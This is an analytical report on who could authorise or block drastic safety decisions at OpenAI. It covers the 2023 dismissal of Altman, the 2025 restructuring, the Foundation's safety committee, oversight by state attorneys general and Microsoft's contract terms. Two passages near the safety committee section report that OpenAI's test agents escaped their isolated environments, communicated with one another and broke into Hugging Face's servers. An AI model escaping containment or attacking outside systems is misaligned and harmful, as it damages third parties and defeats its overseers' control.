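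Toner testified that Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat much more credible and "changed the calculus" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. If OpenAI had collapsed and its researchers had scattered, a director worried about unsafe AI might have accepted the loss. But if nearly all of them went to Microsoft, they would build much the same systems for a company with no comparable mission and no nonprofit above it, so even a director who cared only about the mission had a reason to give in.

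Money added to the pressure, because employees were expecting to sell some of their shares to investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital. The sale closed in February 2024 and valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, an unsigned chapter published in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2025. Ignoring dilution, a $1 million stake would have grown to nearly $2.8 million over that year. During the crisis, outside investors were pulling out of purchases of employee shares, and some considered writing their OpenAI holdings down to zero.

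OpenAI also depended on Microsoft's servers. Altman had once told an interviewer that losing access to them would effectively paralyse the company. Microsoft is not known to have threatened to cut off access during the crisis, and Nadella spent part of the weekend reassuring customers that their services would continue. But the directors could hardly ignore that their main supplier had just offered to employ OpenAI's whole staff.

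Nadella denied at the trial that he had demanded Altman's reinstatement, but he did influence the choice of new directors. According to GeekWire, he objected to two candidates, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because they had ties to companies competing with Microsoft in AI. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board in March 2024. Nadella said that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. The board was legally free to ignore it, but was in a weak position to do so because it had just lost the support of nearly all its staff.

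### The merger talks with Anthropic

While the directors were losing control of OpenAI, they considered handing its leadership to a competitor. News of an approach to Anthropic came out during the crisis. Sutskever later testified that, on the Saturday or Sunday, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know which side had suggested it. The directors then spoke to a group from Anthropic that included its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, his sister Daniela Amodei.

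Anthropic's leaders were excited by the idea but raised practical obstacles, and the talks soon ended. Sutskever could not say what the obstacles were. He was "very unhappy" about the proposal, but none of the other directors opposed it, and he remembered Toner as the most supportive. Toner's own account was more guarded. Lopatto (2026), reporting from the trial, wrote that the board had also discussed making Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI, which Toner called "an option worth considering" among difficult ones.

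The approach to Anthropic is the closest OpenAI's board is known to have come to the second test decision, buying or merging with a rival. The directors could open talks within a day or two of the dismissal without asking any investor, but completing a full merger would have taken much longer, probably with an antitrust review. Since the nonprofit could not merge with Anthropic, the companies would have had to combine OpenAI's for-profit arm with Anthropic or put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. OpenAI's staff were also preparing to leave for Microsoft, so Anthropic risked taking over a company without most of the people who made it valuable.

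### Why the directors acted

The new board appointed Taylor and Summers to oversee an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the investigation found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. OpenAI published only a summary, in March 2024, in which it said that the old board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also said the directors had moved quickly, without conducting a full inquiry, warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond.

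The former directors describe their motive differently. One of them said soon afterwards that the aim was "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission." In May 2024 Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* that they had lost confidence in Altman's honesty with the board, and that AI companies could not reliably govern themselves under the pressure of profit.

Evidence from the trial suggests that the review separated trust from safety too neatly. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026), Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. This appears to be an episode that Sutskever had included in his memo on Murati's word alone. If she is right, the directors had a reason to distrust Altman that was also a reason to worry about safety, because a nonprofit board cannot oversee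 safety if its chief executive misleads colleagues about which checks apply. But this does not show that the directors thought a particular model was about to cause a disaster, or that they planned to halt research.

### The amoral drift argument

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use "amoral drift" to mean the tendency of companies to shed their social commitments under market pressure. Their theory concerns companies with many small shareholders. Suppose a company's shares trade at $100 because it refuses to do something profitable but harmful, and a bidder who would drop the refusal offers $120. Each small shareholder knows that their shares will not decide the outcome, so even those who dislike the harm may take the extra $20. Boards foresee this and drop the commitment themselves to avoid a takeover. Many directors also believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the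 law requires them to maximise the share price.

Within weeks of the crisis at OpenAI, the law professor Roberto Tallarita concluded that a company serious about its social purpose must limit the power of both investors and executives, according to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023).

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* goes further, arguing that OpenAI had protected its board from shareholders when the main danger came from its employees and Microsoft. The company depended on their labour and computing power, and had given them large financial stakes. The chapter calls such groups "superstakeholders" because they want profit as much as ordinary shareholders do and can also bring the company to a standstill. When the board defied them, it had to back down or risk losing the company. On this view, another legal form, such as a public benefit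 corporation, would not have protected the board.

The chapter suggests changing what these groups are paid. A company could award employees more shares if it meets safety goals, or it could borrow from lenders who waive repayment if the company keeps to its mission, and use the money to pay staff in cash. The chapter acknowledges that both ideas have problems. Safety is hard to measure, a three-year share award gives employees little reason to guard against a danger that may take decades to appear, and few lenders would finance an AI company on such terms.

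This account convincingly explains who had leverage in November 2023. It is weaker on motive, and the chapter describes its account as speculation. Hundreds of people had a financial reason to sign the letter, but they may also have signed out of loyalty to Altman, anger at the lack of an explanation or fear of seeing their work wrecked. Sutskever does not fit the theory well. He testified that he was not worried about losing his equity that weekend, and he had already put it at risk by voting to dismiss Altman. His stake was worth about $7 billion by 2026, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

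### Whether better preparation would have saved the decision

Another reading is that the directors had enough power and used it badly. Sutskever himself called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had expected employees not to feel strongly either way. Nadella testified that he could not get a clear explanation from the directors and called the affair "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Nadella is not a neutral judge of the board because he had a large investment to protect. But Shear, whom the directors chose themselves, also wanted evidence that they had not given him.

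Murati had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, and the directors then put her in charge without being sure that she would publicly support his dismissal. If they had secured her support, checked the memo's main claims and explained at least one of them to the staff on Friday, some employees might have waited before choosing a side. Calling Nadella just before the announcement might also have given the directors more time. None of these steps was certain to work. An early warning could have reached Altman, and the directors may have had legal reasons to say little.

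The revolt was probably so fast and so nearly unanimous because the board had prepared poorly. The directors could not wait for it to pass because of the leverage that employees and Microsoft held. A well-prepared board might have been able to uphold this particular dismissal, since a company can change its chief executive without losing value.

If OpenAI's board decided to halt research and assist a rival, employees would expect their shares to lose much of their value and Microsoft would expect to lose new products, however well the directors explained the decision. The amoral drift argument is therefore stronger for that decision than for the dismissal of the chief executive.

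The law professor Jesse Fried, who has studied the episode with Idan Reiter, concludes that the directors' attempt to make OpenAI safer probably made it less safe. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, reports that "nearly all" of the employees threatened to leave, Altman stayed, and the directors and several leading researchers who cared most about safety left. Fried may be right, though nobody knows how OpenAI would have developed if the directors had done nothing.

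### What a board would need for a drastic step

Sutskever waited about a year for a majority, and even then it depended on his own vote, which he regretted within three days. Directors planning a halt could also have a majority that depends on one vote, and the director who cast it would have more time to change their mind. They would need engineers to stop the training runs, and lawyers and researchers to work out what to give the rival, so the plan would be harder to keep secret than a dismissal. Telling these people early would give opponents time to organise, but waiting would leave the directors as unprepared as OpenAI's board was in 2023.

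The directors would also need people to carry out the decision. A board can order its researchers to stop a project, but it cannot make them work for a competitor or stop them from joining a third company that does not intend to halt. If another company has a licence to the technology and enough computing power, a halt may mostly move the work there. Directors who want to slow the whole field would have to consider where their staff would go and whether the company's suppliers would help them move.

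These pressures do much less to restrain a board that wants to harm its rivals by lawful means. Few of the people who forced Altman's return would have had reason to resist if OpenAI's directors had voted to cut competitors off from its models or to sign exclusive contracts with customers. Employees could have expected their shares to rise, and Microsoft might have welcomed the extra business.

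## OpenAI's foundation, safety committee and state attorneys general since October 2025

Until October 28, 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit ran the for-profit arm directly, so the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 could also give the business orders. On that date the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, became the controlling stockholder of a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, which has its own board. The Foundation picks that board and can veto some of its decisions, and a Foundation committee can hold back a model on safety grounds. To get OpenAI Group to do something, however, the Foundation mostly has to appoint directors who agree with it.

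In December 2024 OpenAI had proposed a fuller separation, in which the new company would run the business and the nonprofit would fund charitable work in areas such as health and education. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who both supervise charities, pressed for changes. By May 2025 OpenAI was assuring California's attorney general that the nonprofit would stay in control and become a significant shareholder.

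Three documents set the final terms: OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, which fixes the rights of each share class; a statement of no objection from Delaware's attorney general; and a memorandum of understanding between California's attorney general and the nonprofit. The two attorneys general obtained nearly identical promises, and Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 in all. Not For Private Gain is a campaign against the original plan, and its organisers include Whitmer and a former OpenAI employee.

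### Who owns OpenAI Group

The Foundation started with 26% of OpenAI Group and Microsoft with 27%, a stake then worth $135 billion, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. That left about 47% for employees and other investors.

The current percentages are less certain. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in June 2026 (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*), and 26% of that would be about $222 billion. However, Not For Private Gain (2026) put the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion in September, and the Foundation has reported $167 billion in assets, according to a *New York Times* story quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Some of the gap may come from different valuation dates. If the rest comes from dilution, the Foundation now owns somewhere between a fifth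 and a quarter of the company.

The Foundation holds OpenAI Group's Class N common stock, a special class of shares that carries the right to choose directors, so its control does not depend on this percentage.

### Appointing and removing directors

The Foundation appoints and removes OpenAI Group's directors as holder of the Class N stock, after a vote by the Foundation's own board. No other stockholder takes part. The Foundation has these powers for as long as it keeps its Class N stock, and under the memorandum with the California Attorney General, only the Foundation's board can decide to give that stock up.

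Not For Private Gain reads the certificate as letting stockholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though stockholders other than the foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. This appears to give investors more power than Delaware's default, under which only the class that elected a director can remove that director without cause.

The right is hard to use. If every ordinary share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, the other holders need about 90% of the remaining shares, which they cannot reach without Microsoft. If the Foundation's stake has fallen to 20%, they need about 83%.

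If investors voted to remove a director, the Foundation would appoint the replacement. OpenAI Group appears to have nine directors, so investors could remove only three in a year. They could not use this right to reverse a decision quickly, though directors might still hesitate to anger investors who could remove them.

The larger doubt about the Foundation's power is that its board overlaps with OpenAI Group's. At the reorganisation, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, also sat on OpenAI Group's board. The attorneys general required a second Foundation-only director within a year, and in September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He attends OpenAI Group's board meetings as a non-voting observer. California's memorandum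 asks for a "current" director to serve only on the Foundation's board. Christiano was new, but even OpenAI's critics accept that his appointment met the condition.

The Foundation's board now has eleven members, nine of whom also sit on OpenAI Group's board. If it decides by simple majority, replacing OpenAI Group's directors takes six votes, and at least four of those must come from members who sit on both boards.

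OpenAI also made its chief executive harder to dismiss. Under bylaws from October 2025, two-thirds of OpenAI Group's non-employee directors must agree to a dismissal, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), which relays an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk. Altman is the only employee on the board, so six of the other eight directors would have to vote against him, whereas a simple majority of all nine would be five. The same rule would have made dismissal easier in 2023, when the board had only three non-employee directors and two of their votes would have been enough.

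### The Foundation's vetoes

As long as it holds the Class N stock, the Foundation must approve in writing before OpenAI Group can do any of the following:

- change its corporate governance guidelines;
- change the mission stated in its certificate;
- sell material assets or go through a "Deemed Liquidation Event", a term that in start-up charters usually covers a merger or a sale of control;
- issue more Class N stock;
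- create or issue other stock that votes on the election of directors, with an exception for some Class B stock;
- change the certificate or bylaws in a way that hurts the Class N holder disproportionately.

Most of these protect the Foundation's own position. Only the third covers a major business decision, and it applies much more clearly to a sale of OpenAI Group than to an acquisition by it. The Class B exception makes acquisitions easier, because OpenAI Group can issue that stock to pay for them without the Foundation's consent. The exception also implies that Class B stock carries some vote on directors. That is hard to reconcile with the Foundation's sole power to appoint them, unless it refers to the vote on removing them.

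The Foundation also has a right that comes closer to a power to give orders. OpenAI Group must supply it, free of charge, with the staff, research, models and other resources it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation could use this right to set up a serious safety team of its own, with OpenAI's researchers and models. Passing the models to a competitor would be harder, because any access to research and intellectual property must preserve their value.

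### The mission-only rule

OpenAI Group's directors normally balance competing interests, as other PBC directors do. On "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise", however, the certificate requires them to consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest".

Suppose a finished model would bring in $10 billion this year, but tests show that it helps people carry out cyberattacks. Directors of another PBC could weigh the revenue against the danger, but OpenAI Group's certificate requires its directors to ignore the revenue. A stockholder who sued them for ignoring it would be suing them for following the certificate. The certificate therefore protects directors better than the safe harbour for PBC directors that Cook applied in the MPower case, which still assumes that the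 directors balanced competing interests.

Whether the rule covers an act against a rival depends on what counts as a safety and security issue. Neither attorney general's terms define the phrase, and Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets the wording. The Delaware Department of Justice describes the rule as covering issues related to "the OpenAI enterprise and its technology", which suggests that the rule concerns dangers from OpenAI's own systems.

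On that reading, a decision to halt OpenAI's own training fits easily, as does a refusal to let a competitor use a model it might steal or misuse. Helping a rival is less clear, though sharing safety methods would probably fit, and handing over a model would at least raise a question about the security of OpenAI's technology. An exclusive contract meant to keep chips away from a reckless competitor fits poorly, because the danger would come from the competitor's systems rather than OpenAI's.

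A board could argue for a wider reading, since a disaster at any AI company might defeat the mission. That would set a worrying precedent, because directors convinced that only OpenAI could build AGI safely could then ignore their stockholders, as well as the customers, workers and competitors whom a PBC's board must ordinarily consider if its conduct materially affects them. The rule still would not let them break the law, because it limits what directors may consider and does not expand what the company may do.

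Stockholders who meet the ownership threshold, as the Foundation easily does, could sue over a breach. But nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so they would be defendants in any suit the Foundation brought against that board.

### What the Safety and Security Committee can stop

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board, and its chair may not be an OpenAI Group director. The chair, Zico Kolter, can attend all of OpenAI Group's board and committee meetings and must receive the information its directors receive.

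The committee's main power is to block. It can halt the release of a model or AI system, even one that passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. California's memorandum also calls for a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions relating to safety and security. The committee can also require "mitigation measures", which could presumably include more testing or stronger safeguards. Nothing in the published terms lets it order OpenAI Group to help, buy or cut off a rival.

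It is less clear whether the committee can stop a training run. It oversees both the development and deployment of models, but the strongest measure named in the memorandum is halting a release. The contract or a September 2024 board resolution defining the committee's authority may resolve this, but OpenAI has published neither.

At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, Kolter testified that the safety committee had twice formally requested delays to models, that its requests for more information had held up other releases, and that it had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain, which relays the testimony, notes that details of when and why are missing. The committee existed before the reorganisation, so the delays do not necessarily show how it works under the new structure. Delaying a model also costs the company much less than cancelling it.

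In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environments and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, and around 700 took part in the attack. On June 27, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on July 4, staff patched it and resumed the tests three days later.

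No release was involved, so a committee that mainly reviews releases might have had no occasion to act. It is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee its investigation. The committee consists of part-time directors, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing OpenAI Group. If the Foundation has no such staff, the committee depends heavily on what the company's managers choose to tell it.

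### What the attorneys general can demand and enforce

The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of OpenAI Group, a change to the company's mission, a material cut in the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. Delaware gets notice of the same changes, except the move. The Foundation must also notify California before any material change to the safety committee's authority, and send the state the contract that sets out the committee's approval right.

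Giving notice starts a review in which California's attorney general can ask for further material information and hire experts at the Foundation's expense. A notice that leaves out required facts does not count as filed, so it does not start the 21 days. Outside these reviews, senior OpenAI Group staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI Group must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

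None of this gives either attorney general a veto. If California's attorney general opposed a planned merger, the office would have to persuade the Foundation to refuse consent or ask a court to intervene, ideally before the notice period ran out. It could sue over a breach of the memorandum, and could also use its older power to supervise charities to argue that the Foundation's directors had violated their duty to the mission. Delaware's attorney general has a similar power over that state's nonprofits.

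Not For Private Gain argues that an attorney general could use this second route if the Foundation kept directors who were undermining the mission, or if the safety committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. That seems right in principle, but a court would need good evidence of the directors' motives, and directors could usually say that they had made a difficult judgement honestly.

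California also agreed not to object to the reorganisation, on the condition that the information OpenAI gave it was accurate and complete, and it reserved its rights. If OpenAI had misled the state, California would have grounds to reopen the matter, though reversing the reorganisation would be very difficult with this many investors involved.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said after the deal that "we are not shy to go into the courtroom". The California attorney general's office is investigating the Hugging Face incident, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026.

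Most drastic acts towards a competitor would not trigger the notice requirement. OpenAI Group could halt its own research, buy a rival for cash or refuse to sell to one, and the attorneys general might first learn of it from the news.

### The planned stock-market listing

OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed preliminary paperwork for a listing. Brockman said in November that the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). By December it was aiming for the first half of that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Meanwhile, it was trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, having cut both figures after investors showed less interest than it had expected.

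The filing is confidential, so the share rights OpenAI proposes for public investors are not known. Under the existing terms, OpenAI Group would need the Foundation's written approval to create new shares that vote on the election of directors, and the Foundation would have to notify both attorneys general before agreeing to a material cut in its Class N rights. Ordinary shares without that vote would not affect the Foundation's power to appoint directors.

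Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contract will both remain in force after a listing. Even if they do, the Foundation's percentage stake will probably fall as OpenAI sells new shares. If the Foundation held 15% of the votes, it could block a director's removal only if holders of about another 18% joined it. A listing would also let far more stockholders sue over the balancing duty.

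### Whether the nonprofit's control is nominal

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* had already argued that OpenAI had functioned as a for-profit company since at least November 2023. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, the law professor Maroussia Lévesque (2026) concludes that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all settle conflicts between mission and money in favour of money, although their structures are quite different.

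The overlap between the boards is the most persuasive part of this case. If the nine shared directors are mainly loyal to the company, the Foundation's right to dismiss them is of little use. Not For Private Gain adds that the right would then mostly protect those directors from large investors such as Microsoft. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special powers for the nonprofit, partly to defend against a hostile takeover by Musk.

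Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card* cites a $20 billion contract between OpenAI and the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director D'Angelo held personal stakes. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. These ties make it harder to believe that the directors would readily shut down a profitable product, though they do not prove that anyone has put their own interests first.

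The Foundation has a financial conflict of its own. Its wealth is largely OpenAI shares, so a halt that halved their value could cost it roughly $80 billion that it had meant to give away. Not For Private Gain also warns that the Foundation's warrant for extra shares may reward speed, because it depends on rapid growth in the company's value. The nonprofit had a claim on extreme profits under the old profit caps too, but OpenAI had also reserved AGI technologies for it to govern, a role it has now lost.

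OpenAI says the nonprofit remains in control and that its stake gives it the means to pursue the mission. Kolter's testimony that the committee has delayed models without resistance partly supports this. Taylor's testimony at the same trial gave it less support, because he called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described OpenAI Group as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. The attorneys general described the arrangement very differently.

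The Foundation's powers are legally strong, so calling them "illusory" goes too far. Six determined directors could use them against the wishes of every investor, but it would be hard to find six willing to do so. Christiano's appointment helps, though two independent voices on a board of eleven can raise an alarm much more easily than win a vote.

### Who could authorise, block or reverse each decision

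OpenAI Group's board could decide on its own to halt and assist a rival, and under Delaware's default rules as few as three of its nine directors could approve it. The mission-only rule would protect the decision to halt, and perhaps some of the assistance. Investors have no known right to block the decision, apart from any Microsoft has under its contract, and could remove only three directors in the following year. The Foundation could replace the board to reverse the decision, or to start a halt if the existing directors refused. It could also have its safety committee hold back new models during the dispute. Staff could still leave for a competitor, as they threatened to do in 2023.

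OpenAI Group's board could buy a rival for cash or Class B stock without the Foundation's approval. It would need the Foundation's written approval to sell OpenAI Group or merge it into another company, and both attorneys general would get 21 days' notice of a change of control. A merger would normally also need a stockholder vote and an antitrust review. The Foundation can therefore block a sale, but it can force one only by appointing directors who want it.

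OpenAI's managers could probably do much to cut rivals off from models, chips or customers without a board vote. Such a decision is not on any list of Foundation vetoes, and OpenAI would not have to notify the attorneys general. The safety committee might be able to intervene if the decision raised a genuine safety issue. Otherwise the Foundation would have to replace directors to stop a policy that was probably making it richer, so the realistic challenge would come from the rivals or from antitrust agencies.

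Neither board can authorise the unlawful disruption of a rival. The safety committee could try to block it if it involved OpenAI's models, and stockholders or an attorney general could ask a court for an injunction, but they would all need to find out in time. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, no director is known to have approved anything, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible.

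## Microsoft's contract with OpenAI

Microsoft has never had a vote on OpenAI's board, but it had a contractual right to approve or block OpenAI's 2025 reorganisation. Microsoft invests in OpenAI, licenses its models and rents computers to it, and it can have separate legal claims in each role.

OpenAI warned investors that its mission came before their returns, but Microsoft was also a licensee and a supplier, and the warning did not release OpenAI from its promises to Microsoft in those roles. OpenAI could owe Microsoft no profit and still owe it a copy of a model or payment for servers.

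### The agreements from 2019 to 2026

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its preferred partner for selling what OpenAI called "pre-AGI technologies". In 2020 Microsoft took an exclusive licence to GPT-3, an early language model. Altman told Musk in a text message that OpenAI had given Microsoft a copy of the model but could still release its own work, according to techyes' *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026).

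By early 2023 Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and was planning for a return of $92 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). It was also OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. The companies dropped that exclusivity in January 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026), but Microsoft kept a right of first refusal over OpenAI's new computing needs.

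Microsoft and OpenAI announced a non-binding memorandum in September 2025 and signed a new agreement on October 28, the day OpenAI completed its reorganisation. They amended the agreement in April 2026. The companies have described both sets of terms in short summaries on OpenAI's website (OpenAI, 2025; OpenAI, 2026).

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Exclusive until AGI; lasts through 2032 and includes models built after AGI | Non-exclusive; lasts through 2032 |
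| Microsoft's licence to research methods | Until a panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's use of other clouds to serve customers | Allowed, except for API products | Allowed for all products, though they normally ship first on Microsoft's Azure |
| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | Until a panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
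| OpenAI's purchases of Azure services | A further $250 billion | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft's own work on AGI | Allowed, with computing limits if it uses OpenAI's technology before AGI | Not mentioned |

An API (application programming interface) lets other companies build OpenAI's models into their own software. The summaries don't give the size of the cap on OpenAI's total payments or the percentage of revenue it pays, which press reports have put at 20%.

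In February 2026, Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which called Microsoft's exclusive terms into question. Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that day that their October terms had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). Azure would still host every "stateless" API request, meaning one in which the model keeps no memory of earlier requests, even if it came through Amazon. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the Amazon deal but took no legal action.

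Two months later Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights. In exchange, it stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling OpenAI's products, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reports.

### The AGI clause

For six years, the contract also let OpenAI's board limit Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology. Microsoft's license covered only pre-AGI technology, and the board alone could decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*.

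The original 36-page contract became public as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit. Its definition of AGI, quoted in techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), is almost word for word the one in the OpenAI Charter.

Accounts differ on what Microsoft would have lost under the AGI clause. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) writes that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have become void, whereas GeekWire reports that Microsoft would have lost access to future models. GeekWire's version fits OpenAI's 2019 wording better, since a licence to pre-AGI technology should still cover models that OpenAI built before AGI.

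An OpenAI board that wanted to keep its most powerful system from Microsoft, or give it to a safer rival, could have done so without buying Microsoft out. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried OpenAI might declare AGI too early.

The 2023 agreement apparently made an early declaration of AGI harder. According to documents reported on by The Information in December 2024 and discussed by Willison, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Neither company has confirmed this. If the report is right, Microsoft would have lost access to later models only once OpenAI could pay those investors in full. That protected Microsoft's money, but it was a poor test of whether a system was dangerous, because an AI that could design a weapon might earn far less than a harmless office assistant.

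In October 2025 the companies added an independent expert panel to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. This is the process in the companies' own summary, although GeekWire describes the panel as making the declaration itself. As far as the published terms show, the panel could reject a declaration but could not make one against OpenAI's wishes. The companies did not explain who would choose the experts or publish the definition of AGI the panel would apply. OpenAI had also just abolished the profit caps on which the reported $100 billion test depended.

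By then, much less depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, because Microsoft's licence now included models developed after that point, "with appropriate safety guardrails". A verified declaration of AGI would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, its access to research methods and its revenue share.

The April 2026 amendment removed most of what was left of the AGI clause. OpenAI now pays the revenue share through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison and Directions on Microsoft both read as ending the clause. They are right about the payments, and Microsoft has no exclusive rights left to lose. But the research licence and the computing limits on Microsoft's own work also depended on AGI, and the companies did not mention either in April. If those terms survive, the panel may still have a small role. Either way, OpenAI's board can no longer use a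 declaration of AGI to take its best models away from Microsoft.

### Microsoft's approval rights

The 2019 agreement gave Microsoft approval rights over "Major Decisions", including changes to OpenAI's structure. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who works on corporate deals, testified that these rights covered the conversion of OpenAI's for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. He also said that Microsoft had "zero voting rights" at OpenAI.

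The veto became very valuable in 2025, when part of SoftBank's investment depended on OpenAI completing the reorganisation by the end of the year. Microsoft could hold up both the reorganisation and the money by withholding its approval. According to GeekWire's account of the negotiations, Microsoft's bankers estimated at the start that OpenAI was worth between $122 billion and $177 billion, while OpenAI's bankers put it at $353 billion.

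Microsoft ended up with 27% of OpenAI Group, a longer licence that no longer stopped at AGI, and the $250 billion purchase commitment. In return, it gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing. Outsiders cannot tell how much of this Microsoft owed to its veto, and OpenAI would have needed a good relationship with its main supplier even without the veto. But a party that can block a deal that has a deadline is well placed to improve its own terms, even on matters its veto does not cover.

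The same right complicates OpenAI's 2019 promise to merge with a value-aligned organisation even if its investors received nothing. A merger would probably have changed OpenAI's structure at least as much as the 2025 conversion did. If so, the directors who approached Anthropic in November 2023 would have needed Microsoft's approval to complete a merger, although they did not need it to dismiss Altman.

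It is unclear whether Microsoft still has approval rights. The companies list none in their 2025 and 2026 summaries. AIChief's *Musk's Lawyers' Ill-Advised Attack on Microsoft's Decision Rights* summarises testimony from Wetter that all the limited partners had significant decision-making powers. If Microsoft's rights came with its place in the old partnership, they may have ended when it exchanged that place for shares, unless OpenAI granted new rights. OpenAI would normally have to disclose an important investor veto in a prospectus for a public listing, but its filing is still confidential.

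Microsoft also briefly had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board. OpenAI announced the seat in November 2023, when Altman returned, and Microsoft gave it up in July 2024, telling OpenAI it was confident in the new board's progress. Competition regulators were examining the partnership at the time. Microsoft kept its approval rights after giving up the seat, as the reorganisation showed a year later.

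### If OpenAI halted training

None of the published terms requires OpenAI to train new models, so halting training would not by itself breach them. Microsoft could argue that OpenAI had deliberately made the licence worthless. American contract law implies a duty of good faith in most agreements, but judges are reluctant to use it to add a promise the parties could have included but didn't. They would be even more reluctant to order OpenAI's researchers back to work.

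OpenAI's $250 billion purchase commitment to Microsoft is a bigger problem. Training uses a great deal of computing, so a long halt could leave OpenAI committed to paying for servers it no longer needed. 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) still listed the commitment in October 2026, though OpenAI's payment schedule is not public.

Suppose OpenAI stopped buying with $200 billion of its commitment unspent. If the contract is "take or pay", OpenAI would owe the full amount whether or not it used the servers. Under ordinary contract damages, Microsoft would have to subtract any costs it saved and anything it earned by renting the servers to someone else. If that recovered 80% of the price, Microsoft's loss would be $40 billion. Either sum might make a board reconsider, or bankrupt a company that had just given up its main source of growth.

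OpenAI would also have to keep paying a share of its revenue through 2030, up to the cap. If sales fell because its models were out of date, the payments would fall too, and the companies have published no minimum payment. A halt would not cancel existing debts. OpenAI owed Microsoft $6 billion at the end of June 2026, according to *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026).

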